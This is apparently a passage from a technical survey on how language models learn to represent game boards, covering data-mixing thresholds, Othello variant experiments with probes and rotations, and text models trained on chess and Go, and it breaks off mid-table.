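The argument can be put in a formula. Let F(M) be the lowest loss on web text that a model can reach with M bits of capacity. More capacity helps, but by less and less, which the usual formula expresses as

F(M) = C + A · M^(−α)

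where C is the loss that no amount of capacity can remove, and A and α are positive constants. One extra bit spent on web text lowers the web loss by αA · M^(−(α+1)), the slope of this curve. Now suppose that N equally common biographies make up a share r of the data. A bit spent on one person saves loss only when that person comes up, which happens with frequency r/N. In simplified form, and leaving out a constant that depends on the units, it pays to store the biography when

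r/N > (1 − r) · αA · M^(−(α+1))

The curve on the right-hand side is steep for a small model, because the model still has so much basic grammar and common knowledge to learn from the web. As M grows, the curve flattens, and at some point storing a biography becomes a better use of the next bit of capacity. All the biographies are equally common, so they become worth storing at the same point, and almost all further capacity goes to them until the model has stored them all. If the facts differed greatly in frequency, the common ones would become worth storing first and the transition would look more gradual.

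For small r, the frequency at which a fact becomes worth storing is proportional to M^(−(α+1)). If α were 0.3, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 20 times rarer (10^1.3). Gu and colleagues found that the critical mixing ratio in their experiments also followed a power law in model size.

A share of 0.01% may therefore be enough for a large model, even though the 70-million-parameter model needed a share above 20%. With α at 0.3, the threshold for the same biographies in a model 1,000 times larger would be roughly 8,000 times lower, or a few thousandths of one percent. This extrapolation is rough, because a small error in α makes a large difference when model size grows 1,000-fold, and because the theory assumes a learner that allocates its capacity perfectly.

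Gu and colleagues tested two remedies that follow from the left-hand side of the formula. The first is to discard some of the biographies at random. If half of them go and the mixing ratio stays the same, N halves and each remaining person appears twice as often. A model that was below the threshold can then learn about more people in total, even though its training data describes fewer. The second is to add compact versions of the facts, without the surrounding prose, while keeping the overall share fixed. Each fact then takes fewer tokens, so it can appear more often. Both remedies increased the number of facts that models learned.

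### Adding domain data early or late

A developer who wants a model to know a rare domain could also save that data for the end, when it no longer competes with so much other text. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works as well as mixing the data in from the start. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. They then fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on the narrow domain alone.

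The three domains were symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens each. One version of the model was trained on a domain only during fine-tuning. In other versions, the same tokens also made up between 0.1% and 5% of the pretraining data. At 5%, pretraining repeated the domain data about 33 times (5% of 200 billion pretraining tokens, divided by 300 million).

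The early mixture gave lower loss on unseen domain text than fine-tuning alone in all three cases, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. On proofs, the one-billion-parameter model with early data did better than a three-billion-parameter model without it. Early data closed 81% of the gap between the two model sizes for music and 23% for chemistry.

Baek and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse on new ones. In fine-tuning, the loss on unseen domain text started to rise after about five passes through the data. During pretraining, the model could read the same data dozens of times without overfitting, because general text made up most of each batch. The general text that dilutes a small domain therefore also helps keep the model from memorising it. Mixing general text into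 fine-tuning helped somewhat, but it did not make up for leaving the domain data out of pretraining.

When the researchers cut the music data to 30 million or 3 million tokens, long pretraining repeated it so often that mixing it in early could give worse results than fine-tuning alone. For the 30-million-token set, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. The best share of music also fell as training got longer. A share of 10% was best for short runs, but 2% overtook 5% at around 280 billion tokens.

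All of this work comes from DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, so an independent result is useful. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, trained models of 70 million to one billion parameters on 128 billion tokens each. They compared making program code 20% of the data from an early point with switching entirely to code after 83 billion tokens. The mixture gave better results on Python after fine-tuning, although by the end of the run it would have contained only about 23 billion tokens of code, compared with 45 billion after the switch. The amount of code alone clearly does not explain the difference, but timing and share changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

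Liu and colleagues also found that the extra data had to match the domain. Mixing in code lowered the one-billion-parameter model's loss on Python from 2.17 to 1.89, while mixing in mathematics, general knowledge or high-quality web text left it at 2.17. If the same holds for chess, high-quality data from other domains will not be enough to teach a general model to track a board.

Symbolic music is probably the domain in these experiments closest to chess notation, since both are compact codes unlike ordinary prose. Neither group examined its models' internal representations, so a lower loss on music could come from representing the piece better or from remembering common phrases better.

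### Facts and rules

The biography results are hard to apply to games because a model has to store each fact separately, while a few rules cover every game. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, one person's details amount to about 47 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the details of a million people would take about 23 million parameters, and a second million people would take as many again.

The board state adds no information of this kind. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that any valid sequence of moves determines a unique board state. Walker and Lyons obtained the correct positions for their 10 million games by replaying the moves with python-chess, an ordinary chess library that would need no extra rules for 10 million more. A model that has learned the rules for updating a board can likewise apply them to games outside its training data.

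In the packing argument, this removes N from the formula. A biography is useful only when its subject appears, so adding more people to a fixed share of the training data makes each biography less worth storing. A rule such as "the piece leaves its old square" is useful on nearly every move of every game, and adding more games at the same share does not make it less useful. A game could therefore pass the threshold at a mixing ratio where a large collection of facts would not.

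Tracking a chess board takes at most 25 million parameters, the size of the smaller Chess-GPT, which also stores openings and habits of play. That is 0.025% of a general model with 100 billion parameters. However, 25 million parameters could also hold about a million biographies, so it isn't clear that tracking a board takes little capacity. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a transformer has to carry them out with weighted sums in a fixed number of layers, which may take far more capacity than storing the rules.

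The model can learn part of the task without learning to track the board exactly. It first picks up common openings and the format of the notation, because they are easy to learn and make most games much more predictable. Rough rules about where pieces usually stand improve its predictions further. Exact tracking helps only in positions where these shortcuts fail, which are uncommon in ordinary games. Whether exact tracking is worth the resources it requires therefore depends on how much it adds to the shortcuts, which could be very little.

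If this is right, dilution would make a general model's representation of the board unreliable rather than eliminate it. The model would make legal moves in familiar openings but lose track of pieces in long or unusual games. The specialised models in the previous section showed a milder form of this pattern, even though they were trained on no other data. Whole-board accuracy on random legal games would reveal the problem much better than per-square accuracy on human games.

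Gu and colleagues provide the nearest direct evidence that dilution affects the learning of rules as well as facts. They mixed other text with examples of a simple reasoning task, finding the slope of the line through two points. One formula answers every such question, so the models had no long list of facts to store, but their performance still jumped at a threshold. The result does not give a threshold for chess, because slope problems also need accurate arithmetic, which small language models find hard. But it shows that a model can fail to learn a general procedure when too little of its training data requires it.

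The remedies would also work differently for a game. Discarding half of the biographies helps because the remaining people appear more often, but a model needs varied chess games, rather than repeated ones, to learn rules that hold in new positions. Compact restatements are more promising. Adding a FEN string after some of the moves could help in the same way as the extra piece letters did in Toshniwal and colleagues' experiments.

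An experiment could settle much of this by training the same network on the same chess games while varying only the amount of web text around them. If probes recovered the board equally well when chess made up 100%, 1% and 0.01% of the data, the number of games would matter rather than their share. If accuracy fell sharply at some share and a larger network restored it, chess would have the kind of threshold that Gu and colleagues describe. Mixtures of two games in equal parts cannot answer the question, because neither game is rare.

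### How much chess general models read

A general model would be trained on some chess even if nobody added it deliberately, because the web contains game archives, lessons and discussions. GPT-4's pretraining data also included chess games that OpenAI had selected. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on training strong models with weaker supervisors, states in an appendix that these games were in PGN format and that only games with players rated 1800 Elo or higher were included.

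The statement appears in a description of how the researchers prepared chess puzzles. They converted each puzzle into the full list of moves that led to its position, to match the format of the pretraining data. This format is useful for testing GPT-4 because the model most likely learned chess from transcripts, while diagrams and FEN strings may have been less common in its training data.

The rating filter would remove a large part of an ordinary online archive, since most players in the Lichess data have ratings between 1000 and 2000, according to *ChessGPT*. Because Karvonen's model matched its moves to the players' strength, a model trained only on strong games should tend to predict stronger moves. It would also have seen fewer blunders and the odd positions that follow from them, which may make its internal representation of the board less reliable in the same games where specialised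 models struggle.

The appendix does not give the number of games or their share of the data. Both could be large enough for good board tracking, or one could be far too small. The appendix also describes only one model from 2023, and other developers may have included more chess, less, or none on purpose. So if GPT-4 loses track of a game, it is impossible to tell from public information whether it was trained on too few games, whether other data outweighed them, or whether it represents the board well internally but fails to use that representation.

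## How one network holds several rule systems

In the previous section's packing argument, chess and web text compete for the same parameters, but two domains can also share some of them. A network that has learned to track an 8×8 board for one game might reuse most of that computation for another, and would then need few extra parameters for the second game. Researchers have tested this by training small networks on several versions of Othello at once.

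### Four games on one board

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) defined a family of games by their starting position, the rule for which moves are legal, and the rule for how a move changes the board. They used four games.

| Game | Starting position | A legal move | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Four discs in the centre | Traps opposing discs | All trapped discs change colour |
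| NoMidFlip | Same as Classic | Same as Classic | Only the two outermost trapped discs change colour |
| DelFlank | Discs spread out | Is next to one of the player's own discs | Trapped discs leave the board |
| Iago | Same as Classic | Same as Classic | Same as Classic, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled |

NoMidFlip differs from Classic only when a move traps three or more discs in a line. If a move traps four, Classic turns over all four, while NoMidFlip turns over only the first and last. The boards then differ, as do some later legal moves. Iago has the same rules as Classic but represents the squares with different tokens. Chawla and colleagues describe its vocabulary as sharing no tokens with Classic's, but their networks have only 64 tokens for squares, so the two games must use the same tokens with different meanings.

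The networks have eight layers and 512 activations per token, like Othello-GPT. Single-game models were trained on 20 million random games, and mixed models on 40 million, with 20 million from each of two games. Every model went through its data 250 times, so a mixed model had as much training on each game as a single-game model, and twice as many training updates in total.

### The α score

In a random game every legal move is equally likely, so even a perfect model cannot know which one comes next. The number of legal moves also varies between games, which makes raw prediction errors hard to compare. Chawla and colleagues instead used the score

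α = 1 − KL(P‖Q) / KL(P‖U)

where P contains the true probabilities of the next move, Q contains the model's, and U gives every possible move the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra loss from predicting with the second distribution when the moves really come from the first. A model that matches the true probabilities scores 1, and a model that guesses uniformly scores 0. A model that gives very low probability to legal moves can score below 0.

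Suppose 10 of the 65 possible moves are legal, and a model spreads 98% of its probability evenly over those 10. Then KL(P‖Q) is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, and KL(P‖U) is ln 6.5, or about 1.87. The score is 0.989.

### What the second game costs

| Game | Trained alone | Trained with one other game |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | 0.995 | 0.991 to 0.992 |
| NoMidFlip | 0.988 | 0.983 to 0.984 |
| DelFlank | 0.997 | 0.995 to 0.996 |
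| Iago | 0.994 | 0.991 |

The drop in scores with mixed training is small, though larger than it looks because the scores are so close to 1. In the 10-move example, a fall from 0.995 to 0.991 would mean that the probability on illegal moves rose from about 0.9% to 1.7%. The drop is probably real, because all eight mixed scores are lower than the single-game scores, although the confidence intervals overlap for each game. Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

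Linear probes with the mine/yours labels recovered the board for every game, but somewhat less accurately in mixed models than in single-game ones.

The small loss in performance doesn't show that the games share anything within the network. An eight-layer network might have had enough capacity to represent the two boards separately. Repeating the experiment with much smaller networks would help, because as capacity shrinks, keeping separate boards should hurt performance sooner than sharing one.

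### One set of directions for two games

The probes give more direct evidence of sharing. If a mixed model uses one internal board representation for both games, probes fitted separately on Classic and on the other game should find similar directions for the same fact, such as "C3 holds my disc". Chawla and colleagues compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also looked for the single rotation that best mapped one set onto the other.

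| Probe directions compared | Similarity as found | Similarity after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | slightly higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled directions, for comparison | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The last row shows why a high similarity after rotation needs a baseline. A rotation in 512 dimensions has about 130,000 adjustable numbers and here has to match only 192 pairs of directions (three labels for each of 64 squares), so even meaningless directions line up fairly well.

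Chawla and colleagues tested whether similar directions play the same role in both games by using the probe from one game to edit the network's representation of the board during the other. They added the probe's direction for the desired change at all eight layers and counted errors as Li and colleagues had. The other game's probe worked nearly as well as the game's own, even for Classic and DelFlank, whose directions are only moderately similar. For these pairs, the network seems to use largely the same representation of the board in both games.

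### Games written in different vocabularies

Iago is a harder case because its board directions match Classic's only after a rotation. Chawla and colleagues checked that the rotation works on whole activations as well as probe weights. They fitted one rotation to paired Classic and Iago activations from all layers, then gave the model new Classic games and rotated the activations at one layer. When that layer was any of the first seven, the remaining layers predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, α was −2.9.

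In an earlier experiment, the two boards did not line up. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, wrote ordinary Othello games in several artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the squares. They trained a two-layer probe on games in one language and used it to read the board in another. The probe read 96.5% of squares correctly within a language, but only 53% across two languages with no tokens in common.

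The two experiments agree once we account for the rotation. Hua and colleagues applied their probe without rotating it, and Classic and Iago also look unrelated before rotation.

Shared tokens aligned the model's internal boards across languages. When two languages used the same token for one square, the cross-language probe read 82% of squares correctly, and with two such anchor tokens it read 97%. Languages that wrote some moves with several tokens needed four anchors to reach 97%. When language A shared anchors with both B and C, the boards for B and C also aligned with each other. Without anchors, a model trained on 20 languages grouped them into clusters, and each language shared a board only with others in its cluster.

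Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, offer a possible explanation. They trained a small transformer to add in two languages with no common tokens. The addition was modulo 113, so numbers wrapped around like hours on a clock. The model placed the answers from both languages in nearly the same small set of dimensions, but the directions for equal numbers were unrelated, with a similarity of 0.015. Addition alone doesn't determine which token in one language matches which in the other, because 12,656 relabellings keep every sum correct. When the researchers also trained the model to pick the larger of two numbers, only the correct matching fitted both tasks, and the similarity rose to 0.843. A second copy of the addition task would not have ruled out any of the relabellings.

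Othello has a similar ambiguity. Its starting position looks the same after a half turn of the board or a reflection in either long diagonal, so a network cannot work out from the rules alone which of the four opening moves in one language matches a given opening move in the other. An anchor token for a square off those diagonals would resolve the ambiguity. This may partly explain why so few anchors were enough, although neither study tested it on Othello.

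### What a matching rotation leaves open

Chawla and colleagues take the Iago result as evidence that the network learned a single abstract structure, but two separate copies would also match after a rotation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used a rotation fitted after training to align language models that shared no parameters and had each learned only one language. The MetaOthello networks also had room for two copies, since two boards of 192 directions each would take up at most 384 of the 512 dimensions.

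In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained each model, at sizes of 360 million and 7 billion parameters, on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, with invented facts added to one copy or both. A linear map could largely align the two sets of token representations, but at neither size did training on a fact in one copy measurably help the model answer questions about it in the other. When the researchers made each matching pair of tokens share half of their representation, training on a fact in the other copy became 83% as useful as training on it in the copy used for the questions.

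mOthello gives reason for caution about shared rules too, although a procedure for updating a board may be easier for a network to share than facts are. Hua and colleagues first trained models on games with the same three opening moves, which left room for improvement, and then fine-tuned them on more varied games in one language. Predictions in the other language didn't improve, even when anchor tokens had given both languages a common board representation. They improved only when the model had been trained from the start to predict moves for both languages in one common set of output tokens. So a network can map two notations to the same board and still learn separately for each language how to predict moves from that board.

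One useful test would be to compare the dimensions that the Classic and Iago boards occupy, as Riemenschneider and Frank did for numbers. If the dimensions are the same, the network probably uses shared machinery for both boards, whereas separate dimensions would suggest that it learned the game twice.

### When a sequence fits both games

A shared board creates a problem when the same moves are legal in two games but lead to different positions. The start of a NoMidFlip game often looks like a Classic game, though some discs may already differ between the two boards. To predict well, the model has to weight each game's legal moves by how likely that game is.

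Those odds shift with every move. Suppose both games are equally likely so far, and Classic allows 10 moves while NoMidFlip allows 8. A move that is legal in both has a probability of 1/10 under Classic and 1/8 under NoMidFlip. After that move, the odds are 5 to 4 in favour of NoMidFlip, a probability of about 56%.

The mixed model's internal board reflects this uncertainty. The directions for Classic and NoMidFlip are nearly the same on squares whose state rarely differs between the two games, and they grow further apart as differences become more common. In the last layer, the probability that a square's state differs accounts for 95% of the variation in how far apart the directions are. The directions for empty squares barely differ, since a played square stays occupied in both games.

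A probe can read the odds of each game from about halfway through the network. In the first four layers, it does no better than one given only the list of moves, but from layer 5 onwards it is about 90% accurate. Chawla and colleagues traced the change to a short chain of components. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms the result. The feed-forward part of layer 4 identifies squares on which the two games differ. One of the eight attention units in layer 5 passes this information on, and the feed-forward part of layer 5 processes it further.

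Changing the activations along this chain changes which rules the model applies. On sequences that fitted both games, the researchers measured how the model divided probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Pushing the activations towards Classic raised the Classic-only moves' share from 48% to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip cut it to 1%.

Disabling the chain had little effect on ordinary performance, with the probability on valid moves falling from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. A standard legal-move test would mostly miss a fault like this, because most moves have the same legality across the games.

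### Why the DelFlank board fades

DelFlank allows so many moves that a random DelFlank game almost never stays legal in Classic for long. Of the 20 million DelFlank training games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic at move 5, 19 at move 10, and at most about one after move 12. A longer sequence that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from Classic, so a model loses almost nothing by ignoring DelFlank.

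The mixed model mostly ignores it. On such sequences, probes at layer 5 recover the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%, although the DelFlank probe works well on ordinary DelFlank games. The model also selects Classic in its early layers. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77% and made the model favour DelFlank moves, while the same push at layer 5 had almost no effect on its moves.

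DelFlank supplied half of the training games, so a small mixing ratio can't explain this. However, DelFlank games that looked like Classic were rare. A general model could likewise represent a chess board well after a PGN header and poorly after a bare list of moves that resembles some other kind of text. A poor probe result on one format would then be weak evidence of how well the model represents the board in the other.

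A label can remove the ambiguity about which game is being played. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer trained only on game text, in which every example began with a header naming the game. The model plays chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled back row), Connect Four and Hex at a strong level. However, it is given each position as text and has to update that position by only one move at a time, so its success is not evidence that it could track four games from transcripts.

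### Rare and unrelated domains

MetaOthello doesn't test the kind of dilution that occurs in a general model's training. Each network trained on 20 million games of each variant it learned, and each variant made up at least half of the training data. Every mixture contained just two variants, both closely related to Othello, and no natural language. Chawla and colleagues also used only one size of network.

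An uneven mix of training data can help the rarer domain. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained models on two copies of English with different tokens, keeping the total amount of text fixed. With an even split, the model did only as well on each copy as a model trained only on that copy, with 11% less of its text. With a 90/10 split, the model did as well on the rarer copy as if it had been trained on about twice as much of it, and performance on the common copy did not suffer. The internal representations of matching words also became more alike.

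The benefit shrank when the two languages really differed. A model trained on 90% English and 10% French performed as well on French as if it had read 5% more French, or 27% more when the languages shared tokens for common word fragments. The benefit in the shared-token version disappeared with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that the uneven split made the two languages' representations more alike.

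So it matters how much the common data can teach the model about the rare domain. For example, in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on seven geometry tasks about the same 5,075 cities without giving them the cities' coordinates. The models could not learn to decide whether two line segments between cities cross when trained on that task alone, but they could when it was combined with any of the other tasks, probably because the other task taught them where the cities were.

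*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on data that combined several independent hidden processes. The transformers represented each process along its own directions, at right angles to those of the others, even when they had plenty of spare dimensions.

Chess in a general model's training data probably lies between these cases. Lessons and annotated games describe the same board as the transcripts and use the same square names, which could act as anchor tokens. Most other web text is unrelated to the board. If there is too little related text to help, the model has reason to track the board only if doing so improves its predictions of the transcripts enough to justify the capacity used, and the mixing-ratio thresholds from the previous section apply in full.

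## Adding a game to a model already trained on text

A developer can also train a finished text model on a game, which makes it possible to measure what the text training contributed. If the model learned something useful about boards from general text, it should need fewer games to learn Othello than an untrained copy of the same network. It may need more if text training left its parameters in a state that suits only prose.

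### Othello with and without earlier text training

Yuan and Søgaard ran this comparison in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They used seven network designs, from the smallest GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They trained two copies of each on the games that Li and colleagues had assembled for Othello-GPT, one starting from random parameters and the other from parameters already trained on text.

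The table shows how often the model's top-ranked move was illegal after training on random games. In each cell, the first figure is for the copy trained from scratch and the second is for the copy trained on text first.

| Network | 20,000 games | 200,000 games | 2 million games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.8% / 32.4% | 13.6% / 19.9% | 10.4% / 14.1% |
| BART | 31.7% / 35.8% | 14.2% / 24.4% | 16.3% / 16.6% |
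| T5 | 28.7% / 36.9% | 15.7% / 32.6% | 10.1% / 13.9% |
| Flan-T5 | 23.7% / 25.4% | 21.2% / 45.0% | 7.7% / 8.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | 35.4% / 41.5% | 16.9% / 33.4% | 10.2% / 7.6% |
| Mistral | 34.4% / 30.6% | 17.7% / 18.2% | 8.3% / 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.8% / 39.3% | 20.1% / 23.4% | 9.2% / 10.8% |

With 200,000 games, all seven networks did worse if they had first been trained on text. LLaMA-2's error rate roughly doubled, while Mistral's rose by only half a percentage point. With 2 million games, LLaMA-2 and Mistral did better after text training and the other five did worse. On the full set of more than 23 million games, every copy had an error rate below 0.1%. Text training therefore often slows the learning of Othello, but with enough games the gap on this test closes.

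Individual figures in the table are unreliable. The text-trained Flan-T5 made far more illegal moves after 200,000 games than after 20,000, which is hard to explain unless the training run was unstable. The paper reports only one figure per condition, so a difference of a point or two means little.

When the copies trained on the full set had to generate two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, and six of the seven networks did slightly worse after text training. A model that fails on fewer than 0.1% of single moves should fail on about 0.2% of pairs. Long-term planning, which Yuan and Søgaard associate with this test, doesn't explain the gap, because choosing a legal second move only requires knowing the board after the first.

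The researchers suggest that knowledge of language may bias the models or distract them from the rules of Othello. The training procedure could also be responsible. They used default settings throughout, which may suit random parameters better than trained ones. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the rest of the network fixed, which limits how far a text-trained network can change. The adapter can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-2, BART and T5 also did worse after text training, and the paper mentions no adapter for them.

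The vocabulary probably matters too. The models used the same 60-word vocabulary as Othello-GPT. If those words had no connection to the tokens for "C4" or "D3" in ordinary text, the models could not easily have reused what they had learned from web pages about board games. Hua and colleagues saw a similar effect in mOthello, where training on two notations with no tokens in common did not produce a shared representation of the board.

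After this training, the network predicts only Othello squares, so it is closer to a specialised model with an unusual starting point than to a general model that can also predict Othello moves. The experiment tests whether training on text first helps a network learn Othello, but it doesn't show whether one network can learn the game and retain what it learned from text.

### Why similar representations can still be wrong

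Yuan and Søgaard also asked whether different networks form the same internal picture of the game. They gave two models the same moves, recorded each model's last-layer activations, and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. In one version, they fitted the map using matched positions from 1,000 games. In the other, they used no matches and trained the map to make the two sets of activations hard to tell apart. The average cosine similarity after mapping ranged from 69% to 97%, which they regard as more direct evidence of an internal board than the earlier probe results.

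However, this calculation does not use the true board. If two models recorded only the last move and the number of moves so far, their activations could match perfectly after mapping without encoding the colour of a single disc. Two models that make the same mistakes would also appear similar. The last layer is also a questionable place to compare boards, as it was for Balogh and Jelasity's probes.

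The models in the comparison were poor at Othello. They were the copies trained from scratch on 20,000 games, and between 27% and 38% of their top-ranked moves on random games were illegal. High similarity between them therefore can't mean that they had all found the correct board. The comparison also included no text-trained copies, so it doesn't show whether a model with earlier text training arrives at the same representation as one without.

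There is also no baseline from untrained networks, which is needed because a flexible map can score fairly well even on meaningless matches, as it did on the shuffled directions in MetaOthello. Applying a probe with the mine/yours labels to both copies of each network would have answered the question far better.

### Chess games together with writing about chess

*ChessGPT* (2023) is an early attempt to teach a text model a game while keeping its language ability. It further trained RedPajama-3B, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a large chess collection. The collection included 17.5 million Lichess games, about 3.4 million games by professionals and chess engines, and text from blogs, books and forums. It also included 245,000 games with written comments, which link positions to ordinary language.

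The collection also included 1.9 million exercises that were much closer to direct instruction. The developers generated them with a chess program because they worried that a model would need a great many examples to learn the rules from verbal descriptions. In some exercises, the model had to convert a list of moves into a FEN string or name the legal moves in a position.

They tested the resulting model in two ways. In the first test, which Toshniwal and colleagues also used, the model is given a move's start square and must complete the move. In the second, the model must write out the whole position as a FEN string, and its score is the similarity between its string and the correct one.

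| Test on long games | Before chess training | After chess training | After further chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal end square, real games | 51.9% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Legal end square, synthetic games | 42.2% | 92.8% | 85.1% |
| Similarity of the FEN string, from PGN | 8.9% | 95.4% | 82.7% |

The 95.4% similarity is based on characters rather than squares, so it doesn't show how many boards ChessGPT got entirely right. The FEN string shown earlier for the position after `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3` has 62 characters. A model that put the knight on h3 instead of f3 would get two characters wrong and score about 97%. ChessGPT could therefore have misplaced a piece in most positions and still averaged 95.4%.

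The same arithmetic casts doubt on the researchers' view that similarities below 10% before chess training suggest the original model could not track the board. A program that wrote out the starting position every time would score about 76% on the example above, because most of the string stays the same. A score below 10% suggests that the original model mostly failed to write a FEN string at all. The model may also have had no usable representation of the board, but this test can't show that.

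Even after chess training, ChessGPT's performance depended on the format of the request. The base version scored well on the conversion test but failed to produce a coherent answer when the researchers asked it in ordinary language to convert a PGN transcript to FEN. The chat version handled such requests better but lost accuracy on long games, especially synthetic ones. The researchers suggest a trade-off between language ability and tracking the board. Some of the loss may simply be forgetting, because much of the chat training consisted of general conversations without any chess.

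ChessGPT shows that a text model can learn to report a nearly correct chess position when its training includes that exact task. The developers did not train the same network from scratch on the same data, so the result doesn't show whether the earlier text training helped.

Many later projects gave the model the position, so it no longer had to track it. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes one of these, ChessLLM, which started from another text model with 3 billion parameters and learned from positions paired with their best moves. Its moves were legal 99.11% of the time. *ChessArena* (2025), which presents a chess test for language models, reused ChessGPT's conversations to teach a newer model the rules and basic tactics before training it on games.

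### Go mixed with mathematics and code

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, returned to using lists of moves, in their case from Go. In this game, two players place black and white stones on a 19×19 grid and remove groups of stones that they have surrounded. The researchers started from Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and wanted a model that plays Go well, explains its moves and stays good at other tasks.

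Ma and colleagues collected more than 5 million games by strong players, took 10 million positions from them, and had the Go engine KataGo analyse each one. A program turned each analysis into a short text that gives the player to move, several candidate moves with likely continuations, and finally the best move. They added 100,000 written commentaries and mixed all this with worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. They trained the model on this mixture and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

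The test contains 1,000 positions, and an answer counts as correct if it is among the moves KataGo listed as candidates. The two base models scored 1.4% and 1.5%. Training on the mixture raised their scores to between 60% and 70%, and reinforcement learning raised them to 88.1% and 88.6%. A specialised network that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8%, so the researchers describe their model as comparable to professional players.

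The test does not support so strong a claim. The text model was trained, rewarded and tested on KataGo's choices, while the specialised network was trained to predict human moves, which sometimes differ from KataGo's. The scores therefore show that a text model can learn to agree very closely with a strong engine, but they are a poor measure of whether it would beat a professional. They are even less informative about the model's internal representation of the board, since its move can be on the candidate list even if it represents part of the position incorrectly.

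Ma and colleagues also checked whether the Go data damaged other abilities. They kept the amount of reasoning data fixed, varied the number of Go examples, and trained for one pass over the data. The first three tests in the table use mathematics problems, and the last uses difficult science questions.

| Go examples in the mixture | MATH | AIME | OmniMath | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 73.2 | 65.0 | 61.9 |
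| 500,000 | 97.1 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| 2 million | 96.2 | 72.5 | 66.4 | 60.1 |
| 4 million | 97.4 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 59.6 |
| 10 million | 97.4 | 72.9 | 66.3 | 60.6 |

The largest drop, on AIME with 4 million examples, disappeared at 10 million, so it was probably noise. Adding a large amount of Go data did little or no harm to these abilities. In a second experiment, a model trained on the Go data twice was stronger at the start of reinforcement learning than one trained on it once, but weaker at the end.

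The results show that a network of this size can play Go well alongside its other abilities, so if an ordinary general model plays Go badly, a lack of total capacity is unlikely to be the reason. Neither experiment tests dilution, which would require a comparison with a model trained only on the same Go examples. Go was also not a rare domain in this mixture.

The model still had trouble tracking the board. Its accuracy fell as games got longer, while networks that receive the current board, such as KataGo, stayed accurate. Ma and colleagues then added the position to each question as a 19×19 table of numbers and repeated the training, and the new version stayed accurate even beyond 200 moves. This fits the chess results of Mészáros and colleagues, whose model also received the board as input. The benefit is a little surprising in Go, because stones never move and only captures remove them.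 Without the table, the model can copy most of the position from the list of moves, but it still has to work out from scattered coordinates which stones are next to each other.

Strong amateur players checked 226 answers and judged 218 of the moves correct, but only 125 of the explanations. A model can therefore choose a good move while describing the position wrongly, so what it writes about a board is uncertain evidence of how it represents that board internally.

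### Connecting a text model to a chess network

A text model that lacks a good internal representation of the board can also use one from a chess network. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built a system called QUEEN by connecting SmolLM3, a text model with 3 billion parameters, to a 240-million-parameter network from the chess program Leela. The chess network receives the current position and computes a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. It plays at a near-superhuman level but can't produce text.

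Sixteen added blocks, spread through the text model, connect it to the chess network. In each block, the text model can use the representations of the 64 squares from one layer of the chess network as it processes each word. Early layers of one network connect to early layers of the other. Each block's output starts at zero, so the text model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Training then increases the chess network's influence where that helps.

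Bhaskar and colleagues also added 76 tokens to the vocabulary, one for each square and one for each of the 12 kinds of piece. The existing vocabulary split the names of squares inconsistently, and words like "bishop" and "knight" already had meanings outside chess. With the new tokens, the model can learn representations of e4 or a white knight from scratch, but it can draw less directly on whatever it had learned about these names from chess books. This choice suggests that the developers expected little from that knowledge.

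They then trained the connection to answer questions in four stages, keeping both original networks fixed and updating only the added blocks and the new tokens. In the last two stages, each question included one to eight moves to play from the given position.

| Stage | A typical question | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
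| Moves on the current board | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
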